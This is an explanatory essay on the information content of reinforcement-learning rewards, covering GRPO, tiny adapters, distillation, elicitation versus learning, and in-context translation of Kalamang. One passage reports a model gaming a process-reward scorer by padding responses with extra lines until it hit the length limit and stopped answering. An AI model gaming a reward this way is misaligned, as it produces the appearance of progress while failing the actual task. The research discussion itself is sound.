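The clearest case involves wrong labels. In *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity*, Ma (2026) fine-tuned image classifiers on 5,000 pictures, 20% of which had a random wrong label. Rank-1 LoRA had a lower test loss than full training of the same layers on three of four models, by up to 0.40 nats. In the main experiment, the test loss rose steeply as the rank became high enough for the adapter to fit the wrong labels. With correct labels, it rose only mildly with rank.

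The benefit may not carry over to language models. When Ma ran the noisy-label experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model, rank 1 came within 0.061 nats of full training but didn't beat it. O'Neill and colleagues used data with very few errors and found that LoRA started to overfit after about two passes through 5,000 examples, as full fine-tuning did. Tripling the number of examples lowered LoRA's loss by about 8% on one dataset and 20% on another, far more than any change of rank they tried.

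## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and TinyLoRA: how much information a reward carries

In reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, a model gets at most one bit of information about an answer that may be thousands of tokens long. Even so, this reward can improve a model a great deal. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training with it raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1-Zero started from a base model and had no worked solutions to imitate.

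### One problem, sixteen answers

R1-Zero trained with GRPO, the algorithm that compares a group of answers to the same question, and each group had 16 answers. Suppose a program checks the 16 final answers to a problem and finds 4 of them right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. GRPO gives each answer an advantage,

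$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58.

The model then trains on its own answers much as it would on ordinary text, except that the advantage multiplies each answer's update. A right answer gets the usual next-token update at 1.73 times the strength. A wrong answer has a negative advantage, which reverses the update and makes the answer's tokens less likely. GRPO also limits how much the model can change from one batch of answers, and penalises it for drifting too far from a reference copy.

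Every token in an answer has the same advantage. If a wrong answer contains nine good steps and one arithmetic error, the update makes all ten steps less likely. The good steps recover only because they also appear in right answers, so it takes many attempts to separate them from the error.

When all 16 answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time gets at least one right answer in only about 15% of its groups. If it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, about one group in 6,000 contains a right answer.

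### Bits from a label and bits from a verdict

Suppose an answer is a single token, and the model gives the correct token a probability of $p$. In supervised training the model sees the correct token, which carries $-\log_2 p$ bits. In reinforcement learning the model guesses a token and finds out only whether it was right. Since it is right with probability $p$, the verdict carries on average at most the binary entropy,

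$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

| Probability of the correct answer | Revealed label | Right-or-wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 16.6 bits | 0.00018 bits |
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The first row corresponds to an untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, for which the label carries about 92,000 times as much information as the verdict.

The label's formula gives the information it carries when the model's likeliest answer is correct, while the verdict's formula averages over both outcomes. This is why the verdict seems to carry more when $p$ is above 1/2. At $p = 0.9$, the formulas give 0.15 bits for the label and 0.47 for the verdict. Suppose the model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The label carries 0.15 bits if the first is correct and 4.32 bits if either of the others is, for an average of 0.57, compared with 0.47 for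 a verdict on the first answer.

Averaged over the possible answers, a revealed label carries at least as much information as a verdict on a guess, because anyone who knows the correct answer also knows whether the guess was right. The two carry equal information when there are only two possible answers, because ruling one out reveals the other.

### R1-Zero's 5.3 million bits

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, for a total of 5,324,800 answers. At one bit each, the verdicts on these answers carried at most about 5.3 million bits, or 670 kilobytes.

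This ceiling is approximate. R1-Zero also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the required format. If the correctness and format rewards were each worth 0 or 1, their total had three possible values and could carry up to 1.58 bits. But when the model almost always or almost never solved a question, the verdict on its answer carried much less than one bit.

Thinking Machines Lab gives a more formal argument for the limit. A policy-gradient update, the kind GRPO makes, is the product of a direction and an advantage. The direction depends only on the answer and the current model. Since the model wrote the answer before anyone scored it, the direction contains no new information about which answers earn rewards. That information comes only from the advantage, which carries at most $\log_2 B$ bits if it has $B$ possible values. Other kinds of reinforcement learning could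 get more information out of each attempt, such as by also training the model to predict how its environment will respond.

If rewards carry so little information, a tiny adapter should be able to store all of it. The lab's run on MATH, a set of competition questions, used 320,000 attempts, so its rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter, with about 3 million parameters, can store far more than that.

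Rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning on both MATH and GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. Thinking Machines Lab then ran a larger test with Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a bigger and generally harder set of problems. Training progressed almost identically with full fine-tuning and with adapters of different ranks, and under both methods the models learned to backtrack and check their own work. The lab predicts that a low-rank adapter could also reproduce R1-Zero's results.

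### Thirteen parameters

TinyLoRA, the method Morris and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, goes much further. To each weight matrix it adds the correction

$$\Delta W = U\Sigma M V^{\top}, \qquad M = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u.$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the original matrix and describe the few directions (two in the main experiments) in which it acts most strongly. The $P_i$ are small, fixed random matrices, so training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$. Several weight matrices can share the same numbers, so the whole model can have fewer trainable parameters than weight matrices.

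Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trainable parameters, which take up 26 bytes, and to 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning on the same problems reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and worked best with at least a million parameters.

The starting score is in doubt. A table elsewhere in the paper lists the model at 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, and a smaller model with 3 billion parameters at 76.0%. If 88.2% is right, training 13 parameters added about 3 points rather than 15, and supervised training made the model worse. The table also includes results on harder tests after training on harder problems. The average across six benchmarks was 40.3% before training, 50.1% with 13 parameters, 53.2% with 196 and 55.2% with full fine-tuning. The scores before training and after full fine-tuning come from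 another research group, so differences in how the two groups ran the tests may account for part of the gain.

The training made three passes through 7,500 problems with four attempts each, so the rewards could have carried at most 90,000 bits, one per attempt. The change the model learned is stored in 208 bits of trained parameters, less than a four-hundredth of that maximum.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and that training mainly changed its style, for example by making its answers longer. Later sections discuss whether reinforcement learning ever does more than this, as well as doubts about Qwen models in particular. Llama models improved less than Qwen models in these experiments, and barely at all when fewer than five parameters were trained.

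The researchers think supervised training did poorly because a worked solution doesn't show which of its features matter. The model has to learn the wording along with the method, and a tiny adapter has no room for both. With rewards, features that help correlate with success over many attempts, while the effects of the others cancel out. This explanation is plausible, but the supervised runs also trained on solutions that someone else had written, while the reinforcement learning runs trained on the model's own. Supervised training on the model's own correct answers would show how much of the gap comes from this difference.

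### The argument that rewards are too thin

Dwarkesh Patel argues that reinforcement learning provides little information for most of the time a model is improving. A right-or-wrong verdict carries more than a tenth of a bit only when the pass rate is above about 1.3%. As the pass rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2, there is therefore almost no signal for most of the increase, measured on a logarithmic scale. Updates are also erratic at low pass rates, since most batches contain no right answers and the occasional success has a large effect.

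Patel uses a logarithmic scale because he assumes that each tenfold increase in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computation. This is doubtful, because for a single token, each tenfold increase in the probability of the correct answer lowers the loss by 2.3 nats, and under the Chinchilla formula, each equal reduction in loss takes more computation than the last. Models would then spend more of their training at high pass rates than his chart shows.

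His argument does explain why developers pretrain a model before they use reinforcement learning. R1-Zero could already solve 15.6% of AIME problems when reinforcement learning began, and at that pass rate a right-or-wrong verdict carries up to 0.62 bits.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord counts information per token instead of per attempt. He estimates that a model gains at most 16 bits per token early in pretraining and about 3 bits per token for most of it. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a reward, and an agent working on a long task may write a million. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning provides between a thousand and a million times less information than pretraining for the same amount of computation.

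Ord checks the figure of 3 bits per token by dividing GPT-4's capacity by its training data, using rough estimates of a trillion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. He assumes that each parameter holds about 30 bits, which is how much space it takes up on a computer. In experiments on memorisation, however, models stored only 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could have kept only 0.2 to 0.36 bits per token. The ratio would then be about a tenth of what 3 bits gives, but still in the thousands for a 10,000-token answer.

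Ord thinks reinforcement learning will teach models a narrower range of skills than pretraining does, because rewards carry so little information. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody individually chose, so models such as GPT-3 had abilities that surprised their developers. He expects reinforcement learning to produce deep skill in the areas that developers train for, with fewer unexpected abilities elsewhere. He presents this as his best guess, and counting bits can't show whether he is right.

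### Why a few bits can be enough

Patel and Ord both accept that a bit of information from a reward is usually worth more than a bit from text. Much of the information in pretraining text concerns details such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, whereas every reward is about the task.

The amount of information also doesn't limit how much a model can improve. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing among $N$ fixed candidates conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits, so picking the best of eight training runs adds at most three bits. But a single bit is enough to choose a perfect candidate over a poor one. If a pretrained model already gives a good strategy a probability of one in a thousand, about 10 bits are enough to specify it. Finding out which strategy is good may still take very many attempts.

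Those attempts require no outside data. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps covered 1.6 epochs, which implies about 208,000 different questions, each with an answer or a test that a program could check. The model generated everything else. Patel's and Ord's figures are a good reason to worry about how much computation reinforcement learning uses, but they don't show that it needs much outside data.

Finally, an attempt can produce useful information besides its reward. A failed program comes with an error message, and an unsuccessful search returns documents. An algorithm that records only a reward of 0 discards this information. If that is the main problem, methods that also learn from the information should need far fewer attempts.

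### A teacher that scores every token

In on-policy distillation, the student model writes an answer and a stronger teacher scores each token. The score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for the token minus the logarithm of the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 1/2 and the teacher gives it 1/16, the token scores −3 bits and training makes it less likely. Because every token gets a score, the signal grows with the length of the answer, as it does in supervised training, but the student still learns from its own mistakes.

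Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) compares distillation directly with reinforcement learning. The lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath with rewards for 70 steps, then used the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps. Because distillation could also use shorter answers and smaller batches, the lab estimates it needed 50 to 100 times less computation.

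This is a big saving, but much smaller than counting bits would suggest. An answer thousands of tokens long provides thousands of scores instead of one, yet the number of steps fell only about 7- to 10-fold. The comparison also leaves out the teacher's own training, in which it had to find its strategies through reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab describes reinforcement learning as mostly a search for good strategies, and distillation as a shortcut to a strategy another model has already found.

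Developers can also use a larger model as the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from Qwen's developers, who started with a model that scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, whereas on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. In its own version of the experiment, the lab used on-policy distillation to raise a model's score from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. The model had already been trained on another model's answers to 400,000 prompts, and the lab estimates that reaching 70% by continuing that training would have taken about 2 million prompts in total.

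The lab also tried training the student on a single mathematics problem. The student wrote 5,120 answers to it, the teacher scored every token, and the student roughly matched the teacher on the AIME. Nearly all the information came from the teacher, so it would be misleading to say that the student learned mathematics from one problem.

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the denser signal from distillation helped only when the teacher's reasoning was compatible with the student's and the teacher had abilities new to the student; a higher test score wasn't enough.

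### Rewards for each step

A process reward scores each step of an answer, so it carries more information than a single score for the whole answer and less than a score for every token. DeepSeek-AI did not use neural networks to score R1-Zero's reasoning, because it had found that models learn to exploit such scorers in large-scale training.

A small student project at Stanford shows how this can happen. In *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (2026), Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH using the same algorithm with three kinds of reward. The model solved 37.5% of the test problems before training.

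| Reward | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| One verdict per answer | 52% |
| A score for each step | 48% at its peak, then 0% |
| A teacher's score for each token | 43% |

The process reward came from a second network that scored each line on whether it seemed to be on the right track, without access to the correct answer. Because these scores were summed, the model could increase its total reward by writing more lines. Its responses grew until they hit the length limit, and it stopped giving final answers.

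The sparsest reward gave the best result here, although its 1,600 attempts supplied at most 1,600 bits. It was also the only one of the three that depended directly on whether the answer was correct. However, the comparison puts distillation at a disadvantage, because the teacher's answers averaged about 3,200 tokens and the student had to stop at 1,536.

Rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning with all three rewards. Gernitis concludes that the information in the reward doesn't determine how large an adapter needs to be. That may be right, but these runs covered less than 2.5 million tokens, too few to exceed even a small adapter's capacity.

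Text can supply a reward that is hard to exploit in this way. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) had a model write a short chain of reasoning before predicting the next token of an ordinary document, and rewarded it by how much the reasoning raised the log-probability of the actual next token. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this raised the average on a set of mathematics and science benchmarks from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary training on the same text reached 30.9%. Most of the advantage was in science, and the two methods were within a point in mathematics.

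### Learning from written feedback

Written feedback can explain what went wrong as well as show that something did. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses it to improve a model's instructions without changing its weights. The model tries a few problems, then a language model reads the attempts, the scores and any comments from the evaluator, such as error messages, and rewrites the instructions. If the new version does better on those problems, GEPA keeps it and tests it on a larger set. Later rewrites can start from any version that is the best so far on at least one problem, which keeps the search from getting stuck on a single approach.

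On six tasks with Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average score by 9.6 points, using about 3,900 attempts per task on average. GRPO raised it by 3.7 points with 24,000. The biggest difference was on HotpotQA, where each question requires combining information from several documents. GEPA raised the score from 42.3% to 62.3%, and GRPO raised it to 43.3%. On the same task with another model, GEPA's instructions included advice to look for documents that the first search had missed. GEPA can write that advice directly into the instructions, but it would be hard to learn by making successful answers slightly more likely, as GRPO does.

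Agrawal and colleagues point out that most of GEPA's attempts served only to choose between versions of the instructions. It reached its best results after learning from 79 to 737 attempts. Total attempts are a fairer basis for comparison with GRPO, since choosing a version also uses information from the scores. But GRPO did better on the 2025 AIME, scoring 38% to GEPA's 32%. Better instructions probably help less when the reasoning itself is the hard part.

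Written feedback can also train the weights. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) use one model as both student and teacher. The student writes a program, and the tests return an error message. The teacher is the same model with that message in its prompt, and it recomputes the probability of each token in the original program. A token that led to a division by zero, for example, should get a lower probability. Training moves the student towards the teacher's probabilities, so the feedback affects the tokens that caused the error more than the rest.

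On a set of competitive programming problems, Qwen3-8B scored 48.8% when trained this way, compared with 41.2% when trained with an improved version of GRPO. The method matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. This supports the idea that ordinary reinforcement learning wastes information, although a fourfold saving is far smaller than Ord's ratios might suggest.

Hübotter and colleagues also tested the method on science questions and tool use, where the only outside feedback was whether an answer was right. When the model failed a question, they showed it one of its own successful answers to the same question and had it reassess the failed one. The method averaged 70.2% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, although GRPO did better on a few tasks. Both methods received the same kind of outside feedback, so at least some of GRPO's inefficiency comes from how it uses a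 reward rather than from how little information the reward contains.

The written feedback also helped on problems where verdicts carry almost no information. Hübotter and colleagues chose programming problems that the model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. GRPO can't learn from such a problem until an attempt succeeds. By training on the feedback from its failures, the model found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling would have needed.

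## s1 and one-example training: are new abilities being taught?

The reinforcement learning runs described so far mostly used thousands of problems. In the first half of 2025, two research groups got large improvements from much less data, one using a thousand worked solutions and the other a single problem. One problem seems too little to teach a model mathematics, so many researchers have concluded that such training is elicitation, meaning it brings out an ability the pretrained model already had.

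### A thousand worked solutions

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 problems, mostly in mathematics and science. Each problem came with a reasoning trace (the working a model writes before its final answer) generated by Gemini Flash Thinking, a stronger Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 high-end Nvidia processors (H100s).

| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
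|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| 1,000 selected examples | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| The full pool of 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions. Training on the full pool took 394 processor-hours instead of 7 and added almost nothing to the scores. But AIME has only 30 problems, so the 3.3-point difference there is a single problem. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better with the full pool, so the extra data could still have a useful benefit.

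The 1,000 examples were also far from typical. Muennighoff and colleagues started with a pool of 59,000, discarded badly formatted problems and any that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then sampled across 50 subjects, favoring long traces. Training on 1,000 examples drawn at random from the pool gave only 36.7% on AIME. The selection relied on traces for the whole pool, so the method needed all 59,000 examples even though it trained on 1,000.

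The thousand examples are also long. They average 4,700 tokens each, for a total of 4.7 million, roughly the length of 35 novels, and the model went through them five times. At about 1 bit per token, they carry about 4.7 million bits of information, close to the maximum of 5.3 million that R1-Zero's rewards could have carried. The set is still only about a three-millionth the size of Kimi K2's pretraining data, which has 15.5 trillion tokens.

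The idea that a thousand examples might be enough comes from *LIMA* (2023), which used 1,000 prompts and responses to turn a pretrained model into a chat assistant. It proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining" and later training mainly teaches it which format to use when interacting with people. Muennighoff and colleagues extend this to reasoning, suggesting that pretraining had already exposed their model to a great deal of reasoning and that their examples just activated the ability to reason. In *LIMO* (2025), similarly, a model scored 56.3% on AIME 2024 after training on 817 examples.

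Two details of the experiment fit this reading. Only 53.6% of the solutions in the training set were correct, so the model can't have depended much on the answers. The researchers also raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7% without further training. Whenever the model produced the marker that ends its reasoning, they replaced it with the word "Wait".

However, replacing the Gemini traces with ones from DeepSeek-R1 for the same 1,000 questions raised the score on the 2025 AIME from 26.7% to 50.0%. If fine-tuning only brought out a fixed ability, the source of the traces shouldn't matter this much. Better demonstrations might elicit more, but allowing for that makes the theory difficult to refute.

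Zitong Yang, one of the lead s1 researchers, later discussed the result in *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) under the heading of pretraining as the foundation of capability. The same work describes learning new knowledge from small corpora after pretraining as "highly data-inefficient". If so, a thousand examples probably didn't teach the model much new knowledge, which favours the view that they elicited abilities it already had.

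### One problem, two million attempts

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on a single mathematics problem. Training on the best problem they found raised the model's MATH500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average on six benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems gave 73.6% and 35.9%.

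The most closely studied problem is to find the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. The model could already do nearly all of it. It handled the main steps reliably, and in 58% of attempts it gave 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place. The answer key listed 12.8, but correcting it made little difference, so the model evidently learned little from the answer itself.

Each training step used 128 copies of the problem and 8 attempts at each copy, for 1,024 attempts in total. Before step 100, the model was already solving its training problem almost every time, but its test scores kept rising. When it was trained on a geometry problem, its average score across the six benchmarks rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. By step 2,000 it had made about two million attempts. When it was trained on the sail problem, its working on that problem eventually became multilingual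 gibberish mixed with the correct calculation. Its answers to test questions stayed readable, and it still scored 74% on MATH500.

In GRPO, a group of answers that are all correct gives the model nothing to learn from. Wang and colleagues attribute the continued improvement to an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that encourages varied output. The bonus caused an occasional wrong answer, which the model could learn from. Without the bonus, test scores improved little after about step 150.

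Their comparisons also show how little of the gain depended on knowing which answers were right.

| What Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B received | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.0% |
| The sail problem in its prompt, with a solution the model wrote | 59.0% |
| 20 steps of training with the entropy bonus and no reward | 63.4% |
| The sail problem, with a reward for any answer in the required format | 65.4% |
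| The sail problem, with a reward for the expected answer | 72.8% |

A reward for format alone therefore produced about four fifths of the improvement. The untrained model put a final answer in the required box for only 60% of the test questions, and about 40% of its responses ended in repetition. A second model graded responses whether or not they had a box and gave almost the same scores, which suggests that training made the model more likely to reach an answer as well as to box it. The remaining 7.4 points are harder to attribute to format.

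Prompting did even better with the 7-billion-parameter version of the model. Putting the sail problem in the prompt raised its score from 51.0% to 75.4%, while training on the problem instead raised it to 79.2%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least beat few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples in the prompt and needs no training, before anyone claims it improves reasoning. Measured against the prompted score, one-example training gained about 4 points here, compared with 28 over the original score.

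The effect was also much smaller outside the Qwen family. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still gained at least as much from the sail problem alone as from all 1,209 problems, but both gains were small. Its score rose from 40.8% to 45.8% with the one problem and to 43.2% with the full set.

### Random rewards and the trouble with Qwen

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 percentage points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, and rewards for wrong answers by about 24. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from something already in the model. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, according to the review of this debate in *Checking the Checkers* (2026).

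*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to a bias in GRPO's limit on how much each update can change the model. Suppose the limit is a 20% change in a token's probability. A probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, because it can't exceed 1, so the limit only blocks updates that make that token less likely. For a token with a probability of 0.01, the limit blocks updates in both directions. Random rewards push each token up and down equally often, but because of this bias, the model's most common habits tend to become even more common.

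Qwen often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, even when it can't run the code. In Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, one of the researchers reports that with random and other uninformative rewards, the share of answers that used code rose from about 65% to over 90%, and accuracy rose with it. The model is also sensitive to its prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes an irrelevant prompt that raised Qwen's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points compared with the default prompt.

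Another possible explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a fresh benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The paper also found that much of the apparent gain only returned the model to the score it already had without the chat template, the standard wrapper around a user's question.

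Memorisation doesn't seem to explain everything. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports a small gain on LiveMathBench, where it did not find the same signs of memorisation. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, as one would expect if training had tidied up how the model presents its solutions. The clipping explanation is also disputed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that, with random rewards, clipping mainly changes how varied the model's output is. *Checking the Checkers* cites evidence that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a learning signal and that some models outside the Qwen family benefit too. It concludes that the question is open, since the studies used different prompts, settings and models.

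How well a model is prepared for a particular subject seems to matter more than which model family it belongs to. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even when 70% of the reference answers were wrong. On graph problems they got worse once half the answers were wrong, as Llama did in mathematics and science. *Probe with Participation Trophies* describes a test in which the training problems were strings of random tokens and the rewards were also random. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and this held for OLMo-2, Qwen and Llama models. The instruction was apparently enough to elicit mathematical behaviour, which the random rewards could then strengthen.

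These findings are a good reason to distrust any claim about learning from little data that rests on Qwen models and old mathematics benchmarks. That includes the 13-parameter result, for which Morris and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

### Giving the base model more attempts

If reinforcement learning only elicits, then the base model should be able to solve the same problems given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For a problem that a model solves with probability $p$,

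$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and after training it solves one 90% of the time and the other never. Its average single-attempt score rises from 5% to 45%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in the Minerva benchmark than its trained version. In another experiment, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts,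 fell.

Lucky guesses are a serious worry with so many attempts. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems on GSM8K and, leaving out an ambiguous case, 5 of 6 on AIME. The programming results are more convincing, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

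*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar check on 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved each within 64 attempts. Longer training did improve reasoning modestly, on top of a much larger effect from formatting.

Reinforcement learning isn't even very good at elicitation. Perfect elicitation would let a trained model solve in one attempt whatever the base model could solve in 256. Yue and colleagues tested six algorithms, and all fell more than 40 points short of this.

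Supervised training on a stronger model's solutions gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning traces beat its base model at every $k$. This matters for s1, which was also trained on a stronger model's traces, though far fewer of them. Muennighoff and colleagues sampled their original model 64 times per question and took the most common answer, but its accuracy never caught up with the fine-tuned model's. A majority vote misses rare correct answers, so it can't show whether the original model already had the ability. A pass@k comparison would be more informative.

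### Longer training and harder tasks

In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) give the main evidence that reinforcement learning does teach new abilities. They trained a model for much longer than usual and found that it developed strategies "inaccessible to base models, even under extensive sampling". On some tasks the base model failed however many attempts they gave it, while the trained model succeeded.

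This challenges the strongest form of the elicitation view. Yue and colleagues tested models from fairly short reinforcement learning runs, mostly in mathematics and programming, where pretraining had supplied plenty of examples. They suggested that more training or extended interaction with an environment might give a different result. Their finding that reinforcement learning narrows the range of problems a model can solve may apply more to the training recipes of early 2025 than to reinforcement learning in general.

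NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the gains from ProRL's longer training shrank after thousands of steps, and that performance sometimes got worse. The researchers responded by having the model make more attempts at each problem, so that rare successes were more likely to turn up.

### A very small chance of success

A base model that fails at every $k$ tried still has some chance of success, because a language model gives every possible answer some probability. With unlimited attempts, even an untrained network would eventually write a correct proof. Yue and colleagues concede this and base their argument on what a model can do in a practical number of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024.

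| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success | Bits needed to pick out a success, $\log_2(1/p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million | 20 |

A base model that solves a type of problem once in 10,000 attempts would fail all 1,024 attempts in a test about 90% of the time. But a training run that made a million attempts at such problems would produce about 100 successes, and could make them more common. The ability would then look new in the test, although training had only strengthened one that the base model rarely showed. As with the priors discussed earlier, the number of bits needed rises gradually as the chance of success falls, with no obvious point at which elicitation stops and learning begins.

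New abilities are even harder to distinguish from existing ones when problems have many steps. A model that gets each step right half the time solves a ten-step problem about once in 1,000 attempts and a twenty-step problem about once in a million. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it solves 35% of the ten-step problems and 12% of the twenty-step ones. It seems reasonable to call this a new ability because the model almost never solved such problems before, even though training added no new kind of step.

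The disagreement is therefore partly about definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that supporters of the hypothesis cite different kinds of evidence, such as small datasets, small weight changes and well-designed prompts, and that nobody has defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely. It proposes a definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces a result. Under this definition, one can ask how much information a model still lacks for a task, instead of whether it has the ability.

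To tell whether training teaches new abilities or only elicits existing ones, researchers would need a skill that can't have been in the pretraining data, such as solving problems that depend on an invented rule, with answers too long to guess. They would estimate the base model's success rate using a very large number of attempts and the best prompt they could find, since a poor prompt can hide an ability. Then they would train copies of several models on between one and 100,000 problems, with correct and with random rewards. If training only elicits existing abilities, scores should level off after a few problems, close to what the best prompt achieves, and random rewards should produce much of the gain. If it teaches new ones, only correct rewards should work, and rarer skills should take more data.

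*Select and Improve* (2026) comes close to such a test, because the researchers controlled which strategies their models knew. They fine-tuned models on synthetic problems with two to five steps, using solutions that worked forwards, backwards or in a mixture of the two. Each strategy suited one type of problem. Reinforcement learning then extended the models' accuracy to problems with six to nine steps, which is more than the strictest elicitation view would predict. But models that knew only one strategy levelled off at 50% to 60% accuracy and made almost no progress on the type of problem their strategy didn't suit. Models that already knew both did better, because they could learn to choose between them during reinforcement learning.

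## Translating Kalamang from one grammar book: learning inside the prompt

Kalamang is an endangered language spoken by fewer than 200 people in Indonesian Papua, and the web contains almost no Kalamang text. A language model that translates it must have learned most of the language from the prompt. This makes Kalamang a useful test after the mathematics experiments, in which nobody could be sure what the model could already do.

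### One book and a few hundred sentences

Garrett Tanzer and colleagues introduced the Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB) test in 2023. The prompt can contain linguist Eline Visser's 500-page grammar of Kalamang, a word list and, according to *Cartridges* (2025), 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations.

Tanzer also took the test. According to NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT*, he read the grammar for more than 10 hours, then translated the test sentences over several weeks, using the sentence pairs and the internet for reference.

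The scores below are for translation from English into Kalamang. They use chrF, a 0 to 100 scale that measures how many short runs of characters a translation shares with a reference translation. The Llama 4 scores come from Meta's *Llama 4* page, and the rest come from *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025).

| Translator | Material | chrF |
|---|---|---|
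| GPT-4.1 | None | 17.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Grammar book | 44.7 |
| Tanzer and colleagues' model result | As much as fitted in the prompt | 45.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Whole book | 50.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Half the book | 54.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Sentence pairs | 56.7 |
| Tanzer | All of it | 57.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Book and sentence pairs | 58.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Whole book in the prompt | 59.1 |

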